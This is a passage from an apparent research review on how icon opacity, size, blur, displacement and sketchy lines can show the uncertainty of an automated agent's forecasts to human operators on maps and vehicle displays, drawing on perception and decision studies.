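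Size is the most likely exception. One winning abstract set, for accuracy in space, used points of graded size, so participants did compare regions with something close to it. In the general ratings, people accepted *smaller* as less certain, but the points in that set may have meant the opposite. Brus and colleagues later drew a similar set in which a *larger* point meant less certain, because someone looking for the true position would have to search a larger area. A designer who cites the 2012 study in support of size has to decide which of these meanings operators will see in an aircraft symbol.

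The iconic winners included targets and bullseyes, which somewhat resemble distance from centre. But they are pictures, so a good result for a bullseye doesn't show how well people can judge a single point's distance from the middle. None of the winners varied only opacity or only arrangement.

The labels on the rating screen are a further limit. They marked which end of each set was certain and which was uncertain, so raters judged only whether a stated meaning suited a drawing. Raters never had to work out that a symbol was about certainty, as an operator who sees a pale aircraft without a legend would. They did reject the backward sets, which is good evidence about which way a scale should run once people know what it shows. The experiment did not test whether people would guess what it shows.

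The ratings also depend on how the researchers drew each variable. They showed fuzziness with a blurred, a slightly blurred and a sharp symbol, and size with symbols of three sizes. Size might have scored better with bigger steps, and fuzziness might have scored worse with a clumsier blur. Kinkeldey and colleagues call for further work on how much the findings depend on the symbols used and the design of the experiment.

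An aircraft symbol also has to show more than the green circles, which showed only uncertainty. It has to identify the vehicle, and perhaps show its speed or its suitability for the mission. MacEachren and colleagues left open which methods work best when one symbol has to show both the information and its uncertainty. They also asked whether the symbols would still work at the size of a phone screen, how much the background affects them, and whether the spread of symbols across a map changes how people read it. These questions apply to the faint aircraft. The background is especially likely to affect opacity, because the sea or town beneath a translucent aircraft shows through it.

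### Whether the ratings hold up with other people and tasks

People who study maps for a living may not be typical, so military operators might not give the same ratings. Kinkeldey and colleagues give the example of pilots, who might find an aviation symbol obvious when experts in other fields do not.

A partial repeat suggests that the highest and lowest ratings were not unique to the original group. Kubíček, Konečný and colleagues (2019), in *Coincident Visualization of Uncertainty and Value for Point Symbols*, asked people in China and the Czech Republic to rate fuzziness, colour value and orientation on the same scale. In preliminary results, 70 participants in China again rated fuzziness and colour value high and orientation low. Participants were not asked to rate any of the four variables that Chen and colleagues had suggested. Those variables had mostly received middling ratings in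 2012, and such ratings might vary more between groups.

Brus and colleagues give more reason for caution. They based many of their symbols on the 2012 sets and asked 100 people to rate 28 sets from 1 to 7. Fuzzy symbols again rated highest, in four colours. The researchers then placed some popular and some unpopular sets on an aerial photograph of a forest. They asked 40 people to pick the three best places for a camera to photograph foxes, taking into account how certain each sighting was. Half of the participants were geoinformatics students and half had no such training. A tracker recorded their eye movements during the task.

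The fuzzy symbols did badly in this task. The same fuzzy set, shown with two kinds of legend, ranked eleventh and twelfth out of thirteen for correct choices. Brus and colleagues gave their best overall ranking to saturation, which the 2012 raters had found unacceptable. That ranking combined correct choices with viewing time, the length of the eyes' path and a second round of ratings, so it doesn't measure only how well people read the symbols. Some maps also contained two fully certain sightings and others only one, which may have made some symbols look better than they were. Even so, people struggled with blur despite liking it. The wooded background may have contributed, since a soft edge is easier to see on a plain screen than among treetops.

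Fuzziness did better in the 2012 map task than in the fox study, but the two studies tested different things. In 2012, participants had just seen the legend and compared groups of nine symbols on a simple display. In the fox study, they had to find individual symbols on a photograph and decide what to do with them. An operator choosing between two aircraft on a satellite map is in a situation closer to the fox study.

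The rating experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it could not measure accuracy, but later writers have sometimes treated its ratings as measures of performance. Kinkeldey and colleagues list saturation, hue, orientation and shape among the techniques with lower accuracy in the 2012 study, although these four variables got their low scores in the rating experiment. Roth, who took part in the study, says it found fuzziness (he uses the opposite term, crispness) the most effective variable for showing uncertainty with point symbols. Fuzziness had the highest ratings, but it did not significantly outperform colour value in the map task, and most of the other variables had no comparable test.

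The ratings still influence designs. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) used fuzziness to show sampling error because earlier work had identified it as intuitive. This is a reasonable way to pick a starting point, but it would be a poor way to decide that a display works.

### The researchers' defence and the missing decision

MacEachren and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They described their displays as very simple and their tasks as simple judgements of suitability or retrieval of information. Participants could not interact with the display, for example by switching the uncertainty on and off. The researchers called the results only a step towards understanding how to display uncertainty well.

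The researchers defended the simplicity as necessary for a controlled experiment. If the aircraft, weather and terrain had all varied along with the symbols, nobody could have said which caused a difference in the results. They also argued that simplicity makes the findings more widely applicable, because the ratings concern basic properties that any display can use, such as size and lightness, and the "maps" were plain enough to stand for other displays that group points into regions. Tominski and colleagues accept this argument and apply the findings to diagrams of overlapping groups, such as university students and the courses they take.

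The argument is convincing for simple perception, since people who can quickly tell which of two patches of circles is paler can probably do the same on a plain military display. It is less convincing for what a symbol means, because that depends on what else is on the screen and what operators have seen before. Disordered green dots might suggest uncertainty on an otherwise empty screen but a damaged vehicle on a screen full of vehicles.

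The argument also does not extend to decisions, since neither experiment required participants to make any. The experiments involved no agent or projection, and participants faced no penalty for choosing the wrong region. An operator who sees a faint aircraft on the screen has to weigh the uncertainty against the aircraft's speed, the consequences of arriving late and the quality of the alternative.

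MacEachren and colleagues (2012) called the effect of such displays on reasoning and decisions an equally important question for later research. In *Visual Analytics and Uncertainty*, MacEachren (2015) criticised the field more bluntly, including his own work. He wrote that researchers had concentrated on how to draw uncertain data and how well people could read the drawings, and that when they did study decisions, the decisions were usually trivial. He thought they had "missed more than half of the picture", because in real decisions the options, the possible outcomes and even the problem itself may be uncertain, as well as the data.

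## Opacity and size

To show the uncertainty in a forecast, such as a 60 per cent chance that an aircraft arrives on time, software typically sorts the probability into one of several confidence levels. It then draws an icon on the map, with an opacity or size that represents that level. The icon can mislead because the map behind a faded icon changes how it looks, and because people judge area poorly.

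### How the map changes a faded icon

Software draws a see-through icon by mixing its colour with the colour of the map beneath:

C = *a*F + (1 − *a*)B

F is the icon's own colour (the foreground), B is the background, *a* is the opacity from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), and C is the colour on the screen. Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, describe this kind of mixing as the principle behind the opacity sliders in graphics software. Subtracting B from both sides gives the contrast between the icon and the map:

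C − B = *a*(F − B)

A translucent icon's contrast therefore equals the solid icon's contrast multiplied by the opacity. The table shows this for a dark aircraft icon with a lightness of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Opacity | Lightness on a pale map (0.9) | Contrast | Lightness on a dark map (0.3) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
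| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The solid icon on the dark map has less contrast than the faintest icon on the pale map. On a map with a pale beach beside a dark sea, the icon for the least certain forecast over the beach will stand out more than the icon for a fully certain forecast over the sea.

The table also shows why a designer can use only a few levels. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov, 2026) cites thresholds for telling colours apart on the CIELAB scale, where black and white are 100 units apart. Under ideal conditions people can just notice a difference of 2 or 3 units, but small marks in a complex scene need 10 to 12 or more. If we treat the table's lightness figures as hundredths of that scale, neighbouring levels are 28 units apart on the pale map and 4 on the dark one. This is approximate, because software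 mixes screen colours and not perceived lightness. The pale map therefore has room for about six distinguishable steps between solid and invisible, while the dark map has room for none. Real terrain leaves even less room because its lightness varies from place to place.

A legend lets the operator match an icon to a sample instead of judging its opacity from memory, but the samples need the same background as the icons. If the legend sits on a pale panel, its three samples have lightnesses of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.76. On the dark map, even the faintest icon has a lightness of 0.28, which is closest to the legend's *solid* sample. An operator who matched by lightness alone would read every forecast over the sea as certain.

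### Which end of the scale means "certain"

In *Visual Representations of Meta-Information*, Bisantz, Stone and colleagues (2009) laid coloured regions of varying opacity over various map backgrounds and asked participants to rank and rate them as signs of uncertainty, age or source quality. Participants ordered the opacity levels appropriately, but the direction they found natural depended on which information mattered for the task and on how strongly the region contrasted with the map. In an earlier experiment, Bisantz (2006) found only limited effects of the background, but the direction again varied with the task and with how the experimenters framed the question.

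Schloss and colleagues' work may explain part of this. They timed people reading coloured maps of imaginary animal sightings on white or black backgrounds. Darker colours meant more sightings in some legends and fewer in others, and faster answers showed which meaning people expected. When the colours did not look see-through, people expected darker to mean more on either background. When the colours seemed to vary in opacity, people also tended to expect more opaque to mean more. These two expectations agree on a white background, where a fading colour gets paler, but conflict on a black one, where it gets darker. On black, the expectation about opacity could cancel or outweigh the one about darkness.

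The study concerned quantities, so applying it to certainty is an extrapolation. People expect a more solid icon to mean more of whatever the legend's heading names. The heading "certainty" fits this expectation, because solid aircraft are the more certain ones. Under the heading "uncertainty", people would misread the solid aircraft as the most doubtful. Schloss and colleagues did not test this, but a designer can avoid the risk by using the heading "certainty".

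The 2012 raters accepted a more solid symbol as meaning less certain, which is the opposite of fading. MacEachren and colleagues worded this as "more obscured=less certain" without stating what was obscured. It must have been the feature under the symbol, because a symbol can't hide itself.

The two designs may still follow the same rule, which is to make doubtful information harder to see. MacEachren illustrated his fog with a map of ecological risk from ozone, where thicker fog covered the areas with a less certain risk index. On an operator's screen, the information is in the aircraft icon and the map is only the backdrop, so fading the icon is a reasonable design. The same rule could also explain why the raters disagreed so much about opacity, if some of them attended to the circle and others to the feature beneath it.

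### Drawn size and apparent size

A change of size survives a dark map better than a change of opacity, but people underestimate differences in area. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which apparent size grew roughly as the drawn area raised to the power 0.7:

apparent size ∝ area^0.7

A circle therefore needs about 2.7 times the area, or 1.6 times the diameter, to look twice as large.

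Suppose a designer wants an icon's size to be proportional to the agent's confidence, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Halving the icon's area makes it look about 62 per cent as large as before. Halving its width leaves a quarter of the area, and the icon looks about 38 per cent as large. To make it look half as large, the designer has to cut the area to 37 per cent of the original, which means cutting the width to 61 per cent.

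This correction is only an average. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues note that whether people can notice a given difference in area depends on how far apart the symbols are and how cluttered the background is. Shape also affects how large a symbol looks. They cite research in which people judged the size of squares most accurately and triangles least, and a scatterplot study by Smart and Szafir in which filled or denser shapes looked larger. A thin-winged aircraft icon and a boxy ground vehicle icon might therefore seem to differ in certainty even if the designer gave them equal areas.

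Talkad Sukumar and colleagues tested how well people read one property of a symbol while another varied. They recruited 200 people online and showed them maps of 11 western US states with a symbol on each state. Participants had to click the one state with a high value of a given property, so a random guess would be right one time in eleven. The symbols came in three widely different sizes, with areas in the ratio 1 : 6.25 : 16, and three colours, from pale to dark blue.

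| Property to read | Property to ignore | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Size | 94.4% |
| Size | Shape | 76.0% |
| Colour | Size | 87.8% |
| Size | Colour | 79.6% |

People also took longer to read size while ignoring colour (about 4.5 seconds) than to read colour while ignoring size (about 3.8 seconds). Talkad Sukumar and colleagues recommend using colour or shape, not size, for the most important variable. The result with varying shapes is the more worrying one for a vehicle display, which needs different shapes to distinguish aircraft from boats.

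The study did not test size alone, so it can't show how much of the error came from the second property and how much from the difficulty of judging size. Participants always looked for the high value, which meant the largest or darkest symbol, so the study also didn't test how well people find small, pale ones. An operator looking for doubtful forecasts would have to do this if those forecasts had small, pale icons.

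An operator who judges an icon's size perfectly may still misread what the size means. A small aircraft icon may seem distant, especially on a tilted map, because things look smaller when they are further away. It may also seem unimportant, because many maps use bigger circles for bigger cities. The operator may also think the icon represents a small aircraft.

### Competing meanings in a vehicle display

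Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, gave size and opacity other meanings. They were designing for an operator who wants to know why the planning software has sent a distant vehicle when others are much closer to the target. The operator can't tell from an ordinary map, which shows where the vehicles are but not their speeds or sensors. The operator would have to click on each vehicle, read its speed, altitude and sensors in a pop-up window, and remember them while checking the next.

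In their alternative, an icon's size shows how soon the vehicle can reach the target, with the largest arriving first, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle's sensors suit the task. The best candidates have large, solid icons, so the operator can compare the whole team at a glance. Chen and colleagues class this as level 2 information in the SAT model because it explains the agent's choice and does not show how certain the forecast is.

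A designer could use the same icons to show certainty, with size for the arrival time and opacity for the sensors. The table compares the two schemes.

| Icon | Meaning in Kilgore and Voshell's display | Meaning if size and opacity showed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Large, solid | Arrives soon with suitable sensors | Both forecasts are reliable |
| Large, faint | Arrives soon with unsuitable sensors | Arrival time is reliable, sensor performance is doubtful |
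| Small, solid | Arrives late with suitable sensors | Arrival time is doubtful, sensor performance is reliable |
| Small, faint | Arrives late with unsuitable sensors | Both forecasts are doubtful |

Kilgore and Voshell's rule would make the icon for the fast aircraft at the coastal base large because the aircraft is predicted to arrive earlier, but the other rule would make it small because the wind makes that prediction uncertain.

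The designer could keep size for arrival time and use opacity for certainty. But an operator who knows Kilgore and Voshell's display might then assume that a faint aircraft has the wrong sensors and rule it out, when a new wind report could have shown it to be the best choice. Fading might also make the arrival time harder to read. In Talkad Sukumar and colleagues' experiment, people picked out the largest symbol most accurately when it was also dark. If the same is true of icons on a vehicle display, operators will have the most trouble reading the least certain arrival times.

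### When doubtful icons are easy to miss

A smaller or fainter icon is also harder to notice. *On Varying the Detectability of Symbols to Encode Data Uncertainty*, a thesis in the University of Wisconsin's collection, defines *detectability* as how easily a viewer can notice a symbol, which depends on the symbol's size and its contrast in brightness with the background. Researchers who varied size or colour value to show uncertainty also changed detectability, so their participants may have been responding to how much a symbol stood out rather than to its size or lightness itself.

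The thesis hypothesises that, without a legend, people will tend to take more detectable symbols as more certain, and that they will read uncertainty more accurately from maps that follow this rule than from maps that reverse it.

Other studies give the first hypothesis partial support. The 2012 raters accepted smaller and lighter symbols as less certain, and both are harder to detect on a light background. But they also accepted distance from centre and disordered arrangement as signs of uncertainty. These need not change a symbol's size or contrast, so detectability can't be the only thing that makes a symbol look uncertain. Schloss and colleagues' results also count against a simple version of the hypothesis, at least for quantities. People expected darker colours to mean larger quantities, even on a black background where lighter colours stood out, unless the colours seemed to vary in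 opacity.

In Leitner and Buttenfield's park test, people chose sites best when the *less* certain wetlands were darker. This result fits poorly with the second hypothesis but does not refute it, because the test measured people's choice of site and not how accurately they read the uncertainty.

The consequences of missing an icon depend on what the system is uncertain about. If the operator overlooks an aircraft drawn faint because its arrival time is doubtful, the usual result is a slower vehicle. The consequences could be far worse if the operator misses an approaching boat that the display has faded because the agent can't identify it. A boat with a 30 per cent chance of being an attacker deserves more attention than one that is almost certainly a fishing boat, but a display that ties opacity to confidence would draw the fishing boat solid and the possible attacker faint.

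In *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, written for Australia's defence department, Chung and Wark (2016) warn that signs of uncertainty must not obscure or interfere with the information displayed. They still include opacity among the options for a military headquarters, and suggest combining it with blur and degraded icons when several kinds of uncertainty affect the same report. This would help viewers tell the kinds of uncertainty apart, but it would also make the most uncertain reports the hardest to see.

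### The case for muting weak information

Some information should be less prominent. If the agent predicts that one vehicle will arrive in 11 minutes and another in 13, but either forecast could be wrong by 10 minutes, the operator can learn very little from the difference. Showing the two vehicles in clearly different colours may lead the operator to act on it anyway.

Michael Correll, Dominik Moritz and Jeffrey Heer addressed this problem in 2018 with *value-suppressing palettes*, which use fewer colours as uncertainty grows. A palette for arrival times might have four colours for reliable forecasts (under 5 minutes, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15), two for moderately doubtful ones (under and over 10 minutes) and one for very doubtful ones. This palette needs seven colours, whereas showing all four arrival times at all three levels of certainty would need twelve. With fewer colours, each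 can be more distinct, and the operator can't read a precise arrival time from a forecast that is too uncertain to support one.

Correll and colleagues tested their palettes online against conventional maps that show values and uncertainty independently. People who used the palettes gave more weight to uncertainty in their decisions. This helps only if they had been giving it too little weight. An operator who already avoids every vehicle the system is uncertain about would do worse if they became more cautious.

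Fading has a similar effect. For two icons with the same opacity on the same background, the blending formula gives

C₁ − C₂ = *a*(F₁ − F₂)

Suppose the display uses a dark icon (0.2) for an early arrival and a mid-grey one (0.5) for a late arrival. The two differ by 0.3 when solid but by only 0.06 at an opacity of 0.2, so fading hides the difference between doubtful arrival times, as a value-suppressing palette does. Fading also hides the vehicles, whereas the palette's single colour for very doubtful forecasts can contrast strongly with the map, so that the vehicle's position stays clear even when a weak estimate is hidden. An unidentified boat could likewise have one strong colour that means "identity unknown".

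### Keeping doubtful icons visible

A designer who wants to fade icons can set a minimum opacity. If an icon needs a contrast of at least *m* with the map, the opacity must satisfy

*a* ≥ *m* / |F − B|

With *m* at 0.12, the upper end of the colour threshold for small marks, the dark icon needs an opacity of at least 0.17 on the pale map. On the dark map it would need 1.2, which is impossible, so the designer has to change the icon's colour. A pale icon (0.9) would work there at any opacity above 0.2. These minimums are probably too low in practice, because the threshold is for telling two colours apart, not for noticing an icon while busy with another task.

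Experiments can find better limits. *Alpha, Contrast and the Perception of Visual Metadata* (2008) describes a search for the range of opacities at which a thin grid over a scatterplot is useful but not obtrusive. Its figures would not apply to solid vehicle icons, but researchers could run the same kind of test with the icons and maps that operators use.

Another remedy is to put a small pale disc behind every icon, so that an opacity of 0.6 looks the same over sea and beach and matches the sample in the legend. The map no longer shows through the icons, so this effectively replaces opacity with colour value, which got higher ratings in 2012. However, the discs cover more of the map.

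The designer could also fade only the inside of the icon and keep a solid outline. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues drew a thin black outline around all their coloured symbols, but they did not test the symbols without it, so their results don't show how much it helped.

For a possible threat, it would be safer to leave the icon at full strength and mark the doubt separately, for instance with a question mark beside it. Chung and Wark report that animated signs of uncertainty have generally worked less well in decision tasks than static ones, which counts against making the icon flash. They also describe a target identification task in which people did worse when the display added a written confidence level to a symbol that already showed the degree of uncertainty, and they suggest that the extra text may have overloaded people.

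Pop-up details, another of Chung and Wark's options, keep the text off the map until the operator points at an icon. But the operator has to notice the icon first, and has to check a whole team one vehicle at a time, the slow search Kilgore and Voshell wanted to eliminate.

MacEachren (1992) suggested letting people switch between a view of the data and a view of its uncertainty. A vehicle display could have one setting that draws every icon solid, for checking threats, and another that fades the doubtful ones, for comparing forecasts. The faded view would be dangerous if the operator forgot to switch back, so possible threats should stay solid in both.

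## Distance from centre and disordered arrangement

Designers can show uncertainty by moving the parts of an icon instead of fading or shrinking it. They can place one mark away from the icon's centre (distance from centre) or move many small marks out of line (disordered arrangement). Neither method makes the marks smaller or fainter, so an icon for an uncertain forecast can be as easy to notice as one for a certain forecast.

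MacEachren and colleagues put a circular outline around the symbols in every general set except the one for shape, and kept it the same size in all but the set for size. Distance from centre depends on this outline and the cross-hairs inside it, because without them viewers could not tell a displaced point from a centred one. Viewers can recognise a disordered grid without a frame because they can see that its rows are crooked.

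### Drawing the symbols from a confidence value

The 2012 paper gives no formula for either variable, but simple rules will do. Let *c* be the agent's confidence in a forecast, from 0 to 1. If the ring has radius *R* and the dot inside it has radius *r*, the dot's distance from the centre can be

*d* = (1 − *c*)(*R* − *r*)

The dot sits in the middle at full confidence and touches the ring at zero. For disorder, the designer can start with a three-by-three grid of dots with spacing *s*, and shift each dot horizontally and vertically by random amounts between −*m* and *m*, where

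*m* = (1 − *c*)*s* / 2

The table uses a ring with a radius of 24 pixels. The ring holds either one dot with a radius of 4 pixels or nine dots that are 3 pixels wide and spaced 10 pixels apart.

| Confidence | Single dot's distance from centre | Largest shift of each grid dot in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 0.6 | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 0.3 | 14 pixels | 3.5 pixels |

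A shift of half a pixel is too small to notice, so at a confidence of 0.9 the grid looks regular. At 0.3, neighbouring dots can just touch (10 − 2 × 3.5 = 3 pixels between their centres), and at lower confidence they can merge.

Random shifts also make two symbols with the same confidence look different. With nine dots, the average shift typically varies by about 14 per cent from one symbol to the next, and with four dots by about 20 per cent. The dots may happen to form a row, a cluster or a rough arrowhead, which an operator could mistake for a heading. If the software drew new random shifts every second, the symbol would shimmer. It is safer to draw one pattern for each level, check it for accidental shapes and reuse it.

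### A missed target and a loss of order

The usual explanation for why these symbols might make sense is that they act as metaphors. Kinkeldey and Senaratne list objects in non-matching locations and noisy textures among the metaphors for uncertainty. An off-centre dot may look like a shot that missed its target, and a crooked grid like something that has fallen to pieces. These comparisons are interpretation, since the 2012 raters scored the symbols without giving reasons and may have pictured something else or nothing at all.

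Among the iconic pictures, targets and bullseyes were rated highest for all three kinds of spatial uncertainty, while other pictures were rated highest for time and attributes. However, the ratings of the iconic pictures differed significantly for only one of the spatial kinds, trustworthiness. The researchers also drew different pictures for each kind of uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that a target would have been rated lower than the others for time. The metaphor may still not carry over to an arrival time, because a miss is an error in space, and an operator might take an off-centre dot to mean that the aircraft will reach the wrong place.

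Padilla, Kay and Hullman explain in *Uncertainty Visualization* that a good metaphor could help because people can spend their mental effort on the task, instead of on interpreting the display, if the display matches how they already think about the data. But they add that researchers don't know how people picture uncertainty, so for now any claimed match is an educated guess.

Holliman, Coltekin and colleagues (2019) tested disorder more directly in *Visual Entropy and the Visualization of Uncertainty*, using symbols they designed for temperature sensors in Newcastle upon Tyne. A coloured disc showed the average reading, and the shape around it ranged from smooth to jagged as uncertainty increased. To control the jaggedness, they wrapped a series of numbers around a circle and measured how unpredictable the series was.

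Nineteen people compared the shapes in pairs, and their ranking matched the measure almost perfectly (R² above 0.97). In another test, 15 people searched for symbols representing uncertainty and found them with few errors. People can evidently see degrees of disorder and use them in a search. The ranking does not show that people would take a jagged shape to mean uncertainty without being told, or that they would judge scattered parts as they judge jagged outlines.

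Holliman and colleagues also proposed a separate symbol for sensors with too few readings to calculate a spread. An agent's display needs one too. If the agent has no wind data and can't calculate *c*, setting *c* to zero would lead the operator to think the forecast is worthless, when its quality is unknown.

### Position on a map already means something

The main problem with distance from centre is that position on a map already shows where things are. If the software moved the whole aircraft icon by the 14 pixels in the table, the aircraft would appear 700 metres from its true position at 50 metres per pixel, and 2.8 kilometres from it if the operator zoomed out to 200 metres per pixel. The icon therefore has to stay where it is, and only a dot within a fixed ring can move.

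Even then, the operator may misread the dot. *Where Are You?* reports two experiments in which people were shown their uncertain position on a map like those in satellite navigation, as either a circle or a faded mark. When they saw a single mark of either kind, they assumed they were at its centre. Operators who did the same would place the aircraft correctly if the ring were centred on it. But navigation apps also use a dot for the position and a ring for the margin of error, so an operator might instead take the off-centre dot for the aircraft and the ring for the area it could be in.

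The ring's hard edge could make this worse. Padilla and colleagues describe a study of the blue dot in Google Maps by McKenzie and colleagues, in which people who saw a circle with a hard boundary judged places by whether they fell inside it. The ring on the operator's map only shows how far the dot has moved, so its boundary would mean nothing.

The rule sets only the dot's distance from the centre, so its direction is another difficulty. On a map of moving vehicles, a dot that always moved to the right could look like a heading, and one that moved in random directions could look like an error in a particular direction.

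Displaced symbols can have meanings other than uncertainty. *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization* (Wood, Isenberg and colleagues, 2012) includes a map of London's bicycle hire stations with the symbols moved onto a regular grid. Lines show how far each symbol has moved, and a rougher outline marks a larger move. The displacement comes from the layout and is unrelated to the reliability of the data.

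Distance from centre would be safer to use off the map, for instance beside the arrival times in a list of plans. MacEachren and colleagues intended their symbols for tables and reports as well as maps. But the operator would have to look away from the aircraft to see how uncertain its forecast was, which would defeat much of the purpose of changing the icon.

### What disorder costs

A disordered icon can stay in place on the map, but an aircraft icon is usually a single silhouette, with no parts to disarrange. The designer could break the silhouette into pieces, which might look like damage, or fill it with dots, which leaves little room for the grid. The example above is 48 pixels wide. At half that width, the shifts at a confidence of 0.6 shrink to a single pixel, and the operator would struggle to tell the symbol from a regularly arranged one.

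Operators might also mistake the dots for objects. Nine scattered dots near the shore, for example, could look like nine small boats. *Spatial Thinking in Planning Practice* discusses a similar problem with dot-density maps, on which software places dots at random within each area to show how many people or things are there. It accepts random placement only when the areas are small on the map.

The same dots can show a probability if they are kept in order. An icon array is a grid in which the number of marked icons shows a probability. A quantile dotplot stacks dots along a time axis, with each dot standing for an equal share of the probability. In an example from Padilla and colleagues, 18 of 20 dots lie at eight minutes or later, so a bus has a 90 per cent chance of arriving then. An operator could read an aircraft's arrival time in the same way. Padilla and colleagues also cite several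 studies in which people found icon arrays hard to use when the icons were not in a systematic order. However, a dotplot takes up more space than an icon and requires a probability that the agent may not be able to calculate.

### Blur and sketchy lines

Fuzziness avoids both problems, since a designer can blur a silhouette without moving it or dividing it into parts. But blur causes trouble when the exact edge matters. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* points out that blurred, dashed or sketchy lines can obscure the boundary of a confidence interval.

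Sketchy lines wobble as if drawn by hand. The method resembles disordered arrangement, but it shifts points on a single line instead of separate parts, so it can work on a route or an outline. Researchers have also tested it more thoroughly.

In *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012) first tested whether people would guess that sketchy lines meant uncertainty, which the 2012 ratings had not covered. They showed online participants a diagram or map with some sketchy lines and asked what the lines conveyed. Only 11.7 per cent of the interpretations in 180 usable responses related to uncertainty. The most common interpretation, at 36.7 per cent, was that a sketchy line showed a different kind of connection from a straight one.

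The researchers then gave 168 new participants a list of possible meanings. This time 37 people (22 per cent) chose uncertainty, but more chose drawing style. Another 168 people saw blurred lines, and 38 of them chose uncertainty. Random guessing among about five answers would have produced a similar share. Blur had the highest ratings in the 2012 study, but raters there saw labels explaining what it meant. A high rating therefore does not guarantee that people will understand a symbol without a legend.

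In abstract diagrams such as family trees and bar charts, 28.6 per cent of people took sketchy lines to mean uncertainty, compared with 8.9 per cent on a rail network and a map of buried pipes and cables. Lines on a map already show the shape of something, so a wobbly one can look like a winding track. An operator who saw an aircraft's projected route drawn this way might well expect the aircraft to zigzag. Scattered dots and displaced points could also fail to convey uncertainty on a map for the same reason, but these experiments tested neither.

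People also judge the amount of sketchiness in a line less accurately than the amount of dashing, blur or grey. Four groups of 40 people each rated the strength of one of these effects as a percentage of its strongest version. The average error was 16.6 percentage points for sketchiness, 13.2 for dashing, 12.7 for blur and 12.3 for shades of grey. Boukhelifa and colleagues concluded that people could distinguish three or four levels of each, enough to tell low, medium and high apart but not to read off a value.

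Wood and colleagues found even weaker results with circles and rectangles, where the true differences in sketchiness explained only 23 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. Some of the 80 participants were very consistent, while others showed no pattern. Sketchy outlines also made people worse at comparing the sizes of shapes, which would matter on a display that used size to show arrival time.

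People didn't like sketchy lines much either. When Boukhelifa and colleagues asked which style they preferred for uncertainty, about 68 per cent chose dashing and 3 per cent chose sketchiness, which some called unprofessional. In *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization* (Sterzik, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2023), 18 people who could draw uncertain information however they liked, without colour, used dashing 113 times, sketchy lines 11 times and blur twice. The low count for blur means little because blur is hard to draw with a pencil, but sketchy lines are easy to draw. Dashing may be the better choice for an aircraft's uncertain route.

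### What a fair test would compare

No published experiment seems to have used distance from centre or disordered arrangement to show an agent's projections. The direct evidence for both comes from ratings of abstract symbols.

A fair test would show the same forecasts with each encoding, and also with opacity, with a short written label and with no sign of uncertainty. The symbols should match in size and contrast so none stands out more than another, and the steps between levels should be equally clear. Sterzik and colleagues offer a way to do this for lines. They measured the smallest change people could notice, used it to choose the levels, and checked that other people could sort them.

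Participants should first say what the symbols mean without a legend, then use a legend to read the level of confidence and find the least certain forecast. Padilla and colleagues warn against relying on one task, because people might read blur poorly when they look up a single value but well when they judge a whole area.

The test also needs decisions with known costs. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* provides a model. Participants decided whether to cut power to a circuit before strong winds could start a fire. They earned 5 cents for each decision that turned out right, paid 2 cents whenever they cut the power, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind crossed the danger line. If *p* is the chance of dangerous wind, the expected earnings in cents are

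cut the power: 5*p* − 2

leave it on: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*

The two choices are equally good at *p* = 0.35, with cutting the power better above that chance and leaving it on better below it. Researchers can therefore score the decision regardless of how it turned out. A version for the coastal base could set similar payments based on whether a vehicle arrives in time.

Finally, participants should click on the map where they think each aircraft is. If they click on the displaced dot instead of the centre of the ring, distance from centre is unsafe for that map, even if they read the agent's confidence correctly.

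## Tests in automated cars, target recognition, augmented reality and robots

The 2012 raters judged plain green circles, and their answers had no consequences. People who supervise an automated system have to act on its symbols, for instance by taking the wheel or holding fire. Most tests with such systems concern *classifications*, in which the software identifies something already present, for example by labelling a radar contact as hostile. Of the projects below, only the one on the predicted paths of cars concerns projections.

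A result about classifications may not apply to forecasts. A soldier can often resolve a doubtful classification by waiting until the target is closer, but cannot check a forecast that way. A classification also has a short list of possible answers, each of which can have its own icon, while an arrival time can be wrong by any number of minutes.

### Friend or foe on a radar screen

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested degraded and blended icons as a way to show uncertainty about whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly. Cha and colleagues describe one pair of icons, a skull and crossbones for hostile and a dove for friendly. Participants first sorted, ordered and ranked icons from five sets. The researchers then used three of the sets in a simulated radar experiment, in which participants had to identify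 each contact using one of three displays: degraded icons with probabilities, intact icons with probabilities, or degraded icons alone.

People who saw only degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest, so designers could remove the probabilities without loss. Cha and colleagues don't mention the equal results, reporting only that these people identified contacts better than those who also had probabilities. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, also cite the study as showing an improvement. How much the degraded icons themselves helped is unknown, because all three displays showed the uncertainty in some form and none had intact icons without probabilities.

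Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, had people classify objects and act on the classifications. In a missile defence game, players decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city. The objects were missiles, birds or planes, and the software's classifications were uncertain.

The game used opacity in two ways. Suppose an object has a 30 per cent chance of being a missile and a 70 per cent chance of being a bird. One display drew the most likely identity, faded according to the uncertainty, so the player would see a partly faded bird. Another always drew a missile, with opacity matching its probability, so the player would see a faint missile. A third drew a solid bird. Both faded icons are easy to overlook, but only the faint missile shows the player what the danger is.

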